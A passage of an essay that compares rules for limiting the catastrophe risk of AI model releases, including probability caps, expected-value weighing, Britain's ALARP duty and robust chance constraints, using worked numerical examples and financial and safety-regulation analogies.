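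A fixed public number also makes it harder for companies to bargain. Under the expected value rule with an L of 200,000, monitored release beats unfiltered release by 33 units. A company could get unfiltered release approved by exaggerating its benefit by about a quarter, from 130 to 164. Under the cap, no claim about benefits would get it approved.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) makes a similar argument for training AI systems with absolute constraints. An AI that attempts mass murder might have correctly worked out that this maximizes expected value, but it is more likely to be severely misaligned. Likewise, a company that claims enormous benefits for a release whose risk is far above the cap may be right, but it is probably mistaken or exaggerating. Refusing to consider the benefits makes more sense in a rule for many decisions, where the figures come from people who want a particular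 answer, than in an example where everyone knows the true figures and the refusal looks absurd.

The argument is weaker close to the cap. To get unfiltered release approved, the company would have to understate the probability of catastrophe by a factor of four, and a reviewer might notice. To get a release at 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ approved, it would have to lower its estimate by only 1%, and nobody can check estimates of AI risk that precisely. A fixed cap therefore moves some of the bargaining from benefits to probabilities.

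A public rule can at least prevent splitting by specifying the period and what counts as one release. A year is a somewhat arbitrary period, but a company that must use it can't switch to weeks when that suits its case.

### What each person can object to

Some philosophers defend thresholds as part of morality itself, without appealing to the benefits of a public rule. Tarsney counts Aboodi, Borer and Enoch among those who have answered Smith and Jackson's criticisms. Their defence works if moral constraints exist to protect individuals, so that what matters is the risk each person could object to. Taking a small risk with one person's life and another small risk with a second person's life gives neither of them a stronger objection, so if each act is permissible, doing both is too.

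Huemer points out that this fails when both acts endanger the same person, though he thinks such cases are less common. For AI catastrophes they are the normal case, because each release of a powerful model endangers largely the same people. A limit on individual risk can also permit a disaster whose victims are chosen at random, as in his example of the soldier and the ten cities. The defence is more convincing for medicine or criminal trials than for AI.

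### Deriving a threshold from dominance

Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a principle that almost everyone accepts, which is that we shouldn't choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The first ticket does better if the coin lands heads, but both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1 and only the second can pay $2, so the second dominates. Choosing the first would be hard to justify.

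In the painting example, the game is worth 20 to the person with the tickets and an afternoon of painting is worth 5. Tarsney assumes that keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and that breaking one is worse than any discomfort. Let p be the probability that the person promised to paint. Painting has probability p of being worth more than 20, because it would keep a promise, and going to the game has probability 1 − p of being worth 20. Painting dominates once p is at least 1 − p, so the threshold is 0.5.

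The threshold can be lower if the game might be disappointing. Suppose the home team has a one in three chance of losing, and a loss would make the game worse than painting. The probability that the game is worth 20 then falls to two thirds of 1 − p, and painting dominates once p reaches 0.4.

The derivation answers the complaint about arbitrariness, because nobody had to pick these numbers. But 0.5 is 5,000 times the cap in the release example. Tarsney admits that a judge should not ignore a 0.49 probability that a defendant is innocent, and says that other principles may justify a stricter limit. The derivation also depends on a kept promise being worth more than the game. If withholding a dangerous model has a value of 0, as in the release table, then standard release is more likely than withholding to reach 100 units at any p below 1. Dominance would then forbid the release only if catastrophe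 were certain.

Another of Tarsney's results could bring the threshold much closer to zero. It applies when the decision-maker is very uncertain about the value of everything else that might happen, whichever option they choose. The threshold then rises if choosing the safe option means giving up more, and falls if the possible violation is more serious. This would suit AI better, but a limit that rises with the benefits of taking the risk is closer to the expected value rule than to a fixed cap.

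The theory still has trouble with when to count two acts as one. Suppose someone could stop two dangerous skiers with a single bullet, and the chance that each is innocent is just below the threshold. Tarsney treats this as two choices if the person could also have shot the skiers one at a time, so shooting both is permissible. If the only way to stop either skier is to shoot both, he treats it as one choice, which is forbidden because the combined risk is above the threshold. Tarsney calls this result extremely counterintuitive. By the same reasoning, a company could launch two models together if it could also have launched them separately, but not if they only worked as a pair.

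### Abnormality instead of probability

Smith's proposal to measure risk by abnormality avoids some of these problems. As with the hour in quarantine, splitting the period does not make an outcome easier to ignore. Smith also measures abnormality in whole-number degrees, so a tiny change in probability does not necessarily change the decision. But someone still has to choose the degree at which an outcome is abnormal enough to ignore.

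The larger drawback is that abnormality and probability can differ widely. Nobody may ignore the risk of picking a poisonous pill at random, even if it is 1 in a billion. Conversely, a probable outcome can be abnormal enough to ignore, which Smith finds troubling. Suppose an AI system could fail in 1,000 different ways. Each has a probability of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and would need a special explanation. The total probability of failure is about 1%, but "one of these failures occurs" is only as normal as the most normal of them, so the developer could ignore it. Smith suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high, but this would not help if all the failures were very abnormal.

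### Steeper penalties and bands

Another way to soften the line is to make risk more expensive as it approaches the cap. The developer could, for example, subtract one unit of benefit for every 1 × 10⁻⁶ of catastrophe probability above 8 × 10⁻⁵. Or it could use a penalty that grows without limit as the probability approaches the cap:

**Score = B − 10⁻⁵ / (α − p), for p below α**

| Option | Score with the steady penalty | Score with the unlimited penalty |
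|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | −0.1 |
| Restricted | 60 | 59.9 |
| Monitored | 95 | 94.8 |
| Standard | 81 | 90 |
| Unfiltered | −190 | Forbidden |

Both penalties lead to monitored release. With the steady penalty, the decision doesn't jump at any particular probability, but a large enough benefit can outweigh any risk. For example, if unfiltered release were worth 1,000 units, it would score 680 and be chosen instead.

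The unlimited penalty keeps the absolute limit. The developer switches from standard to monitored release when the probability for standard release reaches about 9.81 × 10⁻⁵, where the two are equally good. The penalty removes the jump in theory, but not always in practice. For example, if standard release were worth 5,095 units, the developer would switch only when the probability was two in a billion below the cap.

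Penalties of this kind also make splitting more attractive. Suppose a developer divides standard release into two halves, each with a probability of 4.95 × 10⁻⁵. Under the steady penalty, the whole release loses 19 units, but neither half incurs any penalty. Only a penalty proportional to the probability, which the expected value rule uses, gives the same total however the risk is divided.

The ceiling on benefits that Lazar and Lee-Stronach propose has a different weakness, which is that each further benefit counts for less. Barrington imagines the head of a charity who will save 5 million lives by going to work, and can save one more by spending an extra dollar on the journey. Under the ceiling, the extra life can be worth less than the dollar. Similarly, an AI company whose other products had already done a great deal of good would have to treat the benefits of its next release as almost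 worthless.

A band replaces the sharp threshold with a range in which the developer has to use judgment. The rule might permit anything below 5 × 10⁻⁵, forbid anything above 2 × 10⁻⁴, and require a review of benefits and risks for anything in between. Safety regulators use bands for a similar purpose. Nobody has to defend the choice between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, because both fall within the band, but somebody still has to choose its edges. Crossing the lower edge only triggers a review, so its exact position matters little. The upper edge is as abrupt as a cap, unless reviewers already reject nearly everything just below it. Companies can also bargain over benefits again inside the band, so a wide band gives up much of what makes a public rule useful.

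### Arbitrariness in the other two rules

Under the expected value rule, the arbitrary choice is the loss figure, L. The rule favours standard release if L is 127,000 and monitored release if L is 129,000, and nobody could justify one figure over the other. But at 129,000 the two options differ in expected value by only about 0.03 units, so choosing the wrong one would hardly matter. Splitting the annual risk into weekly risks does not change the result either, because the 52 weekly expected losses add up to the annual expected loss.

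The serious difficulty is that people may disagree about L by far more than 2,000. In the regulator's calculation, plausible guesses about the share of very large catastrophes gave values of L from 110,000 to 5 million, enough to change the decision from standard release to withholding. The expected value rule is therefore easier to defend than the cap against complaints about jumps and splitting, but not against the complaint that somebody had to choose a number without enough evidence.

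Lexical priority needs neither a cap nor a loss figure, but it avoids them by forbidding nearly everything. It is also more abrupt than a cap, because a tiny difference in probability can override a huge benefit at any level of risk, not only at the cap. It still needs a severity threshold too. If the threshold is 5,000 deaths, a one in a billion chance of 5,000 deaths outweighs the certainty of 4,999 deaths.

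## Spending risk up to the cap, and the duty to go lower

A cap stops a developer from exceeding a set level of risk, but it doesn't penalize extra risk below that level. Under a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴, the developer gives up monitoring to gain 5 units of benefit, although this adds 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ to the probability of catastrophe. The developer would do the same for only 0.01 units. Using up the permitted probability in this way is called risk-filling.

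A developer can use up the cap without wanting risk. If monitored release had the greatest benefit, the developer would choose it and leave 40% of the cap unused. But safeguards usually reduce the benefit. Monitoring needs staff, filters block some harmless requests, and vetting turns customers away. A developer that follows the rule to the letter will drop such safeguards until dropping another would push the risk over the cap.

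Safety improvements can disappear in the same way. Suppose better filters cut the probability of catastrophe under standard release from 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. The developer can now add a feature that provides 1 unit of benefit and raises the probability by 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. The product is slightly better, but the public faces the same risk as it did with the old filters.

The cap only marks the level of risk above which no benefit is enough. A defender of the cap therefore can't conclude that a risk below α is acceptable by definition, however small the benefit. Few people would accept an extra 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ chance of mass death to save the cost of some monitoring staff.

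The other two rules don't have this problem. Under lexical priority, the developer would refuse the new feature and keep the better filters, but would still withhold the model. Under the expected value rule, each unit of probability counts the same at every level of risk. At a loss figure L of 100,000, the feature's extra risk is an expected loss of 4.9 units, so the developer would refuse the feature if its benefit were 1 unit and accept it if the benefit were 10. Riskier products would still offset some safety improvements, but only when their benefit was worth more than the added risk.

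### Investors with a cap on losses

Banks have long used a similar cap. A portfolio's value-at-risk at 1% is the loss that it has only a 1% chance of exceeding over a set period. Keeping value-at-risk below a limit therefore caps the probability of a loss larger than that limit at 1%. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out how a rational investor would behave under such a cap.

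Their investor maximizes the expected utility of wealth at a future date, and must keep the probability of ending below a stated floor no higher than α. The investor can trade continuously and can in effect buy insurance against any state of the market. Insurance is most expensive for the worst states, because a dollar is worth most in a crash.

When the cap makes a difference, the best plan divides the possible states of the market into three groups. In good states, the investor takes the ordinary gains. In moderately bad states, the investor buys just enough insurance to end at the floor. In the worst states, the investor buys no insurance. These uninsured states have a total probability of exactly α, so the investor uses the whole allowance on the states where losses are greatest. Which states go uninsured doesn't depend on the investor's wealth or attitude to risk.

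The settings that Basak and Shapiro use for their graphs show the size of the effect. An investor with logarithmic utility starts with $100 and wants at least $90 after a year. The following figures, worked out from those settings, compare a 1% cap with no limit and with a limit on the expected size of losses:

| Rule | Chance of ending below $90 | Wealth just inside the worst 1% of markets | Wealth in good markets, compared with no limit |
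|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 28% | $45 | 100% |
| Probability cap of 1% | 1% | $40 | about 89% |
| Limit on expected loss | 3% | $74 | about 88% |

The capped investor does worse in a crash than an investor with no limit, because insuring against moderately bad markets costs money and leaves less for every other state, including the worst ones. This happens even though the capped investor still dislikes losses below the floor. An AI developer under a cap has less reason for restraint than the investor, because B leaves out the harm from a catastrophe.

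The cap can also encourage gambling. When the market has fallen and it is unclear whether the investor will end up above the floor, they can hold more shares than an investor with no limit would, hoping to get back to $90. When Basak and Shapiro added such investors to a model of the whole market, share prices became more volatile in downturns and less volatile in upturns.

Their remedy is the limit on expected loss in the last row. It caps the average shortfall below the floor, counting years with no shortfall as zero and giving extra weight to losses in states where money is most valuable. Under this limit, the investor partly insures even against the worst states, and never puts a larger share of wealth into stocks than an investor with no limit.

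Across a range of settings, losses in the worst states were between 1.01 and 16 times as large under the cap as under the limit on expected loss. Basak and Shapiro emphasize these ratios, but they also report that losses were only 1% to 10% larger under the cap than with no limit. Most of the difference therefore comes from how well the limit on expected loss protects the investor. In the example above, the cap also cut the chance of falling below the floor from 28% to 1%, which many investors would consider worth a slightly worse crash.

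A cap looks even better when the decision-maker would otherwise ignore the losses. *Non-concave optimal investment with Value-at-Risk constraint* (2018) studies a life insurance company that invests on behalf of its shareholders. If the company goes bankrupt, the policyholders take whatever is left, so without regulation the company has no incentive to keep money for that case. A cap on the probability of falling short forces it to keep money for more of the bad outcomes, so it invests more prudently and the policyholders are better off.

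AI developers are probably closer to this insurer than to Basak and Shapiro's investor. A bankrupt company could not compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, so its shareholders would bear only a small part of the loss. For such a company, a cap is likely to be much better than no rule, even if it directs safety work to the wrong places.

### Severity past the line

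The cap misdirects safety work because it counts every catastrophe equally. Take the regulator's earlier assumption that 99% of catastrophes would kill 10,000 people and 1% would kill 100 million. Standard release then carries about 100 expected deaths a year, of which 99 come from the larger kind. Suppose the developer can afford one of two safeguards:

| Safeguard | Reduction in catastrophe probability | Reduction in expected deaths |
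|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of the smaller catastrophes | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.49 |
| Eliminate the larger catastrophes | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 99 |

The safeguard against smaller catastrophes frees about 50 times as much room under the cap, but the other safeguard saves about 200 times as many lives. A developer that wanted room for a riskier product would choose the safeguard against smaller catastrophes. If it then used that room for a product whose failures would kill 100 million people, expected deaths would rise by 4,900 a year while the total probability of catastrophe stayed within the cap.

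One response is to limit expected shortfall, which is the average loss across the worst fixed share of outcomes. Under standard release, the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes average about 1 million deaths. Halving the chance of the smaller catastrophes barely changes this figure, but eliminating the larger ones reduces it to about 9,800. The developer would then have a strong reason to choose the safeguard that saves more lives.

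Basak and Shapiro discuss a similar measure by Artzner and colleagues, who had objected to value-at-risk for a different reason. The value-at-risk of two portfolios together can exceed the sum of their separate figures. Similarly, two AI releases can each meet a cap but together exceed it. Basak and Shapiro preferred to limit losses below a fixed floor, because this separates the size of losses more clearly from their probability.

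Limits on expected loss or expected shortfall require estimating how severe catastrophes would be, which is even harder than estimating their probability. As with the loss figure, the estimate depends heavily on the guessed share of catastrophes that are very large. If that share is 0.1%, expected deaths from standard release would be about 11 a year, compared with about 500 if it is 5%.

A simpler response is to set separate caps at several levels of severity, as some safety regulators do. For example, a rule might allow a probability of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for catastrophes that kill at least 5,000 people but only 1 × 10⁻⁷ for those that kill at least 50 million. Standard release would exceed the second cap, because its chance of killing 100 million people is 9.9 × 10⁻⁷. Separate caps require only a rough estimate at each level, and they stop the developer from replacing the risk of small catastrophes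 with the risk of huge ones.

Risk-filling can still happen under all these limits. A developer limited to 100 expected deaths a year has no more reason to stay at 50 than a developer with a cap has to stay at half of it. To change that, the rule has to impose some duty that applies even below the limit.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law imposes such a duty. Companies must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, even if the risks are already below the limit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains how this fits with fixed limits in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Its framework has three regions, shown here with the boundaries for a member of the public:

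| Region | Annual risk of death to an individual | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Maintain good practice and take any further measures that are reasonably practicable |

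The upper boundary works much like a cap. HSE bases it on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, and notes that weighing costs against benefits would set no upper limit on risk. Below the boundary, comparing costs and benefits matters most.

HSE also says that its upper limits "rarely bite". The limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year, but in 1999/2000 the death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture and 1 in 21,000 in construction. If employers in those industries had let the risk rise to the limit, many more workers would have died. The gap doesn't prove that the duty to go lower made the difference, since employers have other reasons to avoid accidents, but it shows that a limit alone can be a poor guide to the risk people actually face.

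The duty depends on a comparison that the Court of Appeal set out in 1949, in a case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave out a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant by comparison.

This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure is worth taking only if its benefits exceed its costs. ALARP can require a company to take a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth, but not one that costs far more. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not.

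Inspectors can put this into numbers with a disproportion factor, the highest ratio of cost to benefit at which a company must still take a measure. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says the factor starts just above 1 and rises with the risk.

HSE still relies on the three-region framework it first published in 1988. In 2025 it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

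### ALARP and the five options

HSE's boundaries concern the risk to one person, so an AI rule could copy their structure but would need its own figures. Suppose the cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴ is the start of the intolerable region for the probability of catastrophe, and 1 × 10⁻⁶ is the top of the broadly acceptable region. Unfiltered release is then intolerable. Standard, monitored and restricted release are tolerable if the developer has taken every reasonably practicable precaution, and withholding is at the edge of the broadly acceptable region.

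With a loss figure L of 100,000 and a disproportion factor of 3, the developer can test each further reduction in risk:

| Step | Benefit given up | Expected loss avoided | Three times that loss | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to monitored | 5 | 3.9 | 11.7 | Yes |
| Monitored to restricted | 35 | 4 | 12 | No |
| Restricted to withhold | 60 | 1.9 | 5.7 | No |

Under ALARP, the developer must monitor the release, because monitoring gives up 5 units and the developer can be required to give up as much as 11.7. It need not restrict the release to vetted customers, because that would give up 35 units, more than the 12 it can be required to give up. The expected value rule at the same L would lead to standard release, since monitoring gives up 5 units to avoid a loss of only 3.9. ALARP is therefore more cautious here than either the plain cap or the expected value rule.

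If the factor is fixed, comparing the options one step at a time gives the same answer here as the expected value rule with L tripled to 300,000 and unfiltered release ruled out. This closely resembles Barrington's filtered maximization, which also discards the most dangerous acts and then weighs the rest. Unlike filtered maximization, ALARP overstates the loss by design. HSE argues that this bias partly makes up for imprecise estimates, since underestimating a large risk leads to more unexpected deaths than underestimating a small one.

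Under ALARP, a developer can still relax its safeguards sometimes. If better filters meant that monitoring removed only 1 × 10⁻⁵ of catastrophe probability, the loss avoided would be 1 unit. Three times that is less than the 5 units that monitoring costs, so the developer could stop monitoring. HSE accepts such changes as long as the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Unlike risk-filling, this requires the developer to show that the safeguard is no longer worth its cost.

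The duty is also far less demanding than lexical priority at very low risks. If withholding the model carries a risk of 1 × 10⁻⁶, a security measure that cuts this to 1 × 10⁻⁷ avoids an expected loss of 0.09 units, or $900,000 if a unit is worth $10 million. With a factor of 3, the developer would have to pay up to $2.7 million for the measure, while lexical priority would require it at any price.

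### The loss figure returns

One objection to ALARP is that it needs a figure for the loss, L, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone who refuses to put a value on mass death cannot say whether monitoring is worth 5 units. If L were 10,000, monitoring would avoid an expected loss of 0.39 units, and even three times that is too far below 5 to justify it.

But the loss figure has less influence here than under the expected value rule. With a factor of 3, the developer chooses monitored release for any L between about 43,000 and 292,000, a nearly sevenfold range. If L is much too low, the developer may stay with standard release, but the cap still rules out unfiltered release. The cap therefore limits the damage from a bad guess about L, while even a rough L prevents the worst of the risk-filling. This seems better than avoiding L altogether, which in effect values the catastrophe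 at zero below the cap.

The disproportion factor is harder to defend. HSE has no formula for it and says that inspectors must argue for a figure in light of all the circumstances. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn circular on major accident hazards, said the factor should rise from at least 1 at the bottom of the tolerable region, and mentioned a suggested maximum of 10. It said it was unclear how the factor should rise between those points.

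How the factor rises with probability can determine whether the developer must restrict the release. Suppose the factor goes from 1 at a probability of 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 10 at 1 × 10⁻⁴, and the developer already uses monitored release. If the factor rises in proportion to the added probability, it is about 6.4 at 6 × 10⁻⁵, and the developer has to give up at most 25.5 units for restricted release. Restricting the release would mean giving up 35 units, so the developer can continue with monitored release. If the factor instead rises by the same amount each time the probability doubles, it is about 9, the limit is 36 units, and the developer must restrict the release. The guidance gives no reason to choose one curve over the other.

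The starting point also matters, and a less careful developer can face a stricter requirement. HSE tells inspectors to compare each option with the present situation, and to require the option with the lowest remaining risk whose costs are not grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 6, a developer at standard release would have to move to restricted release, because the 40 units it would give up are less than six times the 7.9 units of loss avoided. But a developer that already monitored its release could stay there, because moving to restricted release would give up 35 units, and six times the loss avoided is 24.

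For new installations, HSE starts from an option known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice, which removes part of this anomaly. An AI rule could remove the rest by requiring the developer to justify each step separately. Then the large gain from monitoring could not help justify a restriction that isn't worthwhile on its own.

### Who judges what is practicable?

The cost of a precaution also depends on whose losses count. HSE counts the money, time and trouble that a measure requires of the company, minus any savings to the company. Taken literally, this would leave out most of what the public loses when a developer restricts an AI model. Suppose moving to restricted release loses 35 units, of which the developer loses only 10 and users lose the rest. The cost would then be below the limit of 12, and the developer would have to restrict the release. An AI rule should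 count users' losses as well, since B includes benefits to everybody.

HSE says that if a measure moves the same hazard elsewhere, the added risk there should count against the measure. For example, a fan that removes fumes from a workshop may blow them towards the neighbours. Similarly, restricting the release of one AI model might drive some users to a rival model with weaker safeguards. If that added 1 × 10⁻⁵ to the risk from the rival model, restricted release would reduce the total probability of catastrophe by 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 4 × 10⁻⁵.

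In most workplaces, nobody has to do these calculations. Inspectors compare a company's precautions with recognized good practice, which HSE establishes in discussion with employers, trade unions and other groups. When a technology is too new for good practice to exist, HSE recommends going back to the basic comparison of risk and cost. Advanced AI would probably need this comparison often. Even if every developer took the same precautions, that would not prove that those precautions were adequate, since HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good enough.

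The developer also knows far more than the regulator about which precautions are possible and what they would cost. ALARP deals with this partly by putting the burden of proof on the company. HSE's withdrawn circular reduced the company's task to answering two questions: what more could it do to reduce the risk, and why hasn't it done so? A developer that hadn't considered monitoring couldn't answer the first question, and one that had rejected it would need figures to answer the second.

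HSE also does not consider whether a particular company can afford a measure, so a small AI company could not avoid monitoring by showing that it lacked the money. But HSE makes a rare exception when the essence of a business depends on a project's basic design, and in that case it could not reject the design. A company whose whole business was a public chatbot might claim this exception against restricted release, so whoever writes an AI rule should decide in advance whether to allow it.

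If the company and the regulator still disagree, the courts decide. This makes the duty enforceable, but companies may not know what it requires until late in a project. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* acknowledges that uncertainty can add cost and delay to nuclear projects. To help, the department, the industry and its regulators agreed on ten principles, including more open discussion between companies and regulators. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation*, a report on Britain's nuclear regulator, raises the need for clearer guidance on gross disproportion and better knowledge of what regulatory decisions cost.

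A cap is much easier to check than ALARP once there is an agreed estimate of the probability. ALARP requires that estimate as well as a loss figure, a disproportion factor, a list of possible precautions and the cost of each. A regulator with few staff might struggle to enforce ALARP even if it could enforce a cap well. It could start by publishing a short list of precautions it considers practicable for every release, then require a full comparison only for the riskiest releases.

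### Dropping the fixed limit

In *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, Aven and Vinnem (2005) argue that a risk limit is unnecessary when companies have to keep reducing risk below it anyway. They write about Norway's offshore oil and gas industry, which had used upper limits on acceptable risk for more than 20 years. Many people there believed that a risk analysis was meaningless without such limits. The ALARP principle applied too, but the limits played a more active part than they did in Britain.

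Aven and Vinnem propose a system with no predefined limits, in which cost-effectiveness in a broad sense guides decisions. They describe it as closer to the British use of ALARP, though not a direct copy. Their proposal would remove the target that makes risk-filling possible, since an analyst could no longer complete the analysis just by showing that the estimated risk was below a limit.

The release example gives them some support. Suppose L is 100,000 and the factor is 3. A developer that starts from unfiltered release and considers one step at a time must adopt standard release, because that step gives up 30 units, which is below the limit of 90.3. It must then adopt monitoring. The developer ends up at monitored release with or without the cap.

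The cap matters when the developer exaggerates the benefits. Without a cap, exaggeration could get unfiltered release approved under ALARP, as it could under the expected value rule. Claiming a benefit of 200 units instead of 130 would be enough. Moving to standard release would then appear to lose 100 units of benefit, above the limit of 90.3 for that change, and moving straight to monitored release would appear to lose 105, above the limit of 102.

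HSE gives a more principled reason to keep an upper limit, which is that society regards some risks as unacceptable whatever the balance of costs and benefits. Aven and Vinnem could reply that a sufficiently high loss figure would express the same judgment. But that figure would also require very expensive precautions against small risks, whereas an upper limit applies only to large ones.

In a later paper, *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities and not the industry?* (2012), Aven and Eirik Abrahamsen consider who should set such limits. AI developers mostly write their own frameworks. A duty to justify every omitted precaution to an outside regulator is likely to protect the public better than a cap that the developer chose for itself.

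## Applying each rule when the probability is uncertain

A developer usually has several estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and some idea of how far to trust each, rather than one agreed figure to compare with a cap. Suppose it is 92% confident that the safeguards on a new release are sound, in which case the probability of catastrophe over the year is 1 × 10⁻⁵. It also sees an 8% chance of an undiscovered flaw, which would raise the probability to 1 × 10⁻³. If the cap is 1 × 10⁻⁴, the decision depends on how the rule turns these beliefs into one number.

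| Reading of the cap | Figure compared with the cap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Passes |
| Mean | 8.92 × 10⁻⁵ | Passes |
| 95% upper bound | 1 × 10⁻³ | Fails |

The median is the midpoint of the developer's beliefs and falls within the 92%. The mean is the average of the figures, weighted by the developer's confidence in each. The 95% upper bound is the lowest figure for which the developer is at least 95% confident that the true probability is no higher.

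### What each reading permits

If the developer uses the median, it can ignore any danger it considers less likely than not. Even if the flaw would create a 50% chance of catastrophe, the median would still be 1 × 10⁻⁵, although the overall chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. The median is therefore a poor choice for a cap of 1 in 10,000.

The mean avoids this problem. For someone with these beliefs, the mean of 8.92 × 10⁻⁵ is the probability of catastrophe, so using it is the most literal way to apply the condition P(catastrophe) ≤ α. But about 90% of the mean comes from the possible flaw, which the developer knows least about. Raising the chance of a flaw from 9% to 10% would take the release from passing to failing.

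The upper bound is stricter here. It permits a release only if the developer is at least 95% confident that the risk is within the cap, so somebody must also choose the confidence level. Whether a release passes also doesn't depend on how far the risk might exceed the cap. A developer might put the risk at 1 × 10⁻⁵ but see a 4% chance that it is 10%. The release would pass the 95% bound, even though its mean risk is forty times the cap. If the developer instead saw a 6% chance that the risk is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, the bound would block the release, even though its mean risk is only 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Requiring both the mean and the upper bound to meet the cap would stop the release in the first case, but would still block it in the second.

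Some people would object that the mean treats a well-understood release and a poorly understood one alike. In a 1961 thought experiment, Daniel Ellsberg offered a bet on either of two urns, one with 50 red and 50 blue balls and the other with the same colours in unknown proportions. Many people prefer the first urn. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls this preference ambiguity aversion and cites evidence of it in insurance, financial markets and rhesus macaques. A regulator shouldn't adopt the attitude just because it is common. A better reason for caution is that estimates of AI risk may all be wrong in the same direction.

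### A cap that holds for every distribution in a set

One way to build in this caution is a robust chance constraint. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, define it as a chance constraint that must hold for every probability distribution in a chosen set, even the worst one:

**The largest value of P(catastrophe under x), over all distributions in the set, must be at most α.**

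For example, suppose a developer expects one serious attack during the year. The attack causes a catastrophe only if it gets past both the filters and the monitoring, each of which fails against 1 attack in 100. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail 1 time in 10,000, and the release just meets the cap. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives a bound for when nobody knows how the failures are related. The chance that both fail could then be as high as the smaller of the two separate chances, which here is 1 in 100, a hundred times the cap. This worst case is plausible, since an attacker skilled enough to beat the filters may also know how to avoid the monitors. The developer could narrow the range by testing the two safeguards together.

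For the release with the possible flaw, a set containing both probabilities has a worst case of 1 × 10⁻³, so the release would fail however unlikely the flaw was. A milder version applies the worst case only to the 8% chance of a flaw. If that chance lies between 6% and 9%, the mean is at most 9.91 × 10⁻⁵ and the release passes. If the range is 5% to 12%, the mean could be as high as 1.29 × 10⁻⁴ and the release fails. The choice of set can therefore matter as much as the choice of α.

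### Knowing only the mean and variance

Operations researchers have studied decisions in which the average and standard deviation of a quantity are known but the rest of its distribution is not. In a hypothetical example, a team investigates serious attempts to misuse a model, and a catastrophe follows if there are more attempts in a year than the team can handle. The number of attempts per year averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of 100. The developer wants the probability of overload to be at most 1 × 10⁻⁴.

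If the number of attempts follows a normal distribution, the team's capacity must be 3.72 standard deviations above the average, or about 1,372 attempts. If the developer knows only the mean and variance, the capacity has to be enough for every distribution that shares them. Let X be the number of attempts, μ its mean, σ its standard deviation and k the safety margin in standard deviations. Whenever X is at least μ + kσ, the square of X − μ + σ/k is at least (kσ + σ/k)². The average of that square is σ² + σ²/k². The probability that a non-negative quantity reaches some level is never more than its average divided by that level, so:

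**P(X ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ (σ² + σ²/k²) / (kσ + σ/k)² = 1 / (1 + k²)**

Setting this bound equal to α gives k = √((1 − α)/α), the formula in both surveys. At α = 1 × 10⁻⁴, k is about 100, so the team would need capacity for about 11,000 attempts, eight times as many as under the normal distribution.

No smaller margin is enough, because one distribution reaches the bound exactly. It has 999 attempts in almost every year and about 11,000 in 1 year out of 10,000. This pattern is very unlike ordinary variation, but it roughly describes a world in which someone occasionally discovers and publishes a new method of attack.

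The cost of not knowing the distribution rises steeply as the cap gets lower:

| Cap | Margin under a normal distribution | Margin for any distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 standard deviations | 4.36 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.72 | 100 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | 1,000 |

Küçükyavuz and Jiang give 5% or less as a typical range for α. At 5%, the robust margin is less than three times the normal one, which many businesses could accept. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, the robust margin is 27 times the normal one.

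Knowing more about the distribution's shape allows a smaller margin. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe a study of scheduling power plants around two wind farms with uncertain output. The schedules were cheaper when the planners assumed that the distribution of forecast errors had a single peak. The same assumption would reduce the margin at 1 × 10⁻⁴ from 100 standard deviations to about 67. But it would do so by excluding the distributions a developer should worry about most, those with a second, distant peak, such as the one with the newly published attack.

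The mean and variance may be unknown too, and then they have to be estimated from samples, as *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2021) points out. With enough data, a decision-maker can instead use the set of all distributions within a certain distance of a reference distribution, and shrink that distance as more data arrive. *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (2024) describes one such set, with the distance limited to β. The probability of catastrophe can be β higher under a distribution in this set than under the reference, so a cap of 1 × 10⁻⁴ can be met only if β is below 1 × 10⁻⁴. Nobody knows the distribution of outcomes from an AI release that precisely, so a robust constraint on the whole release would usually forbid it. Robust constraints are therefore most useful for parts of the problem that developers can measure,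 such as how often two safeguards fail together.

### What clean tests can show

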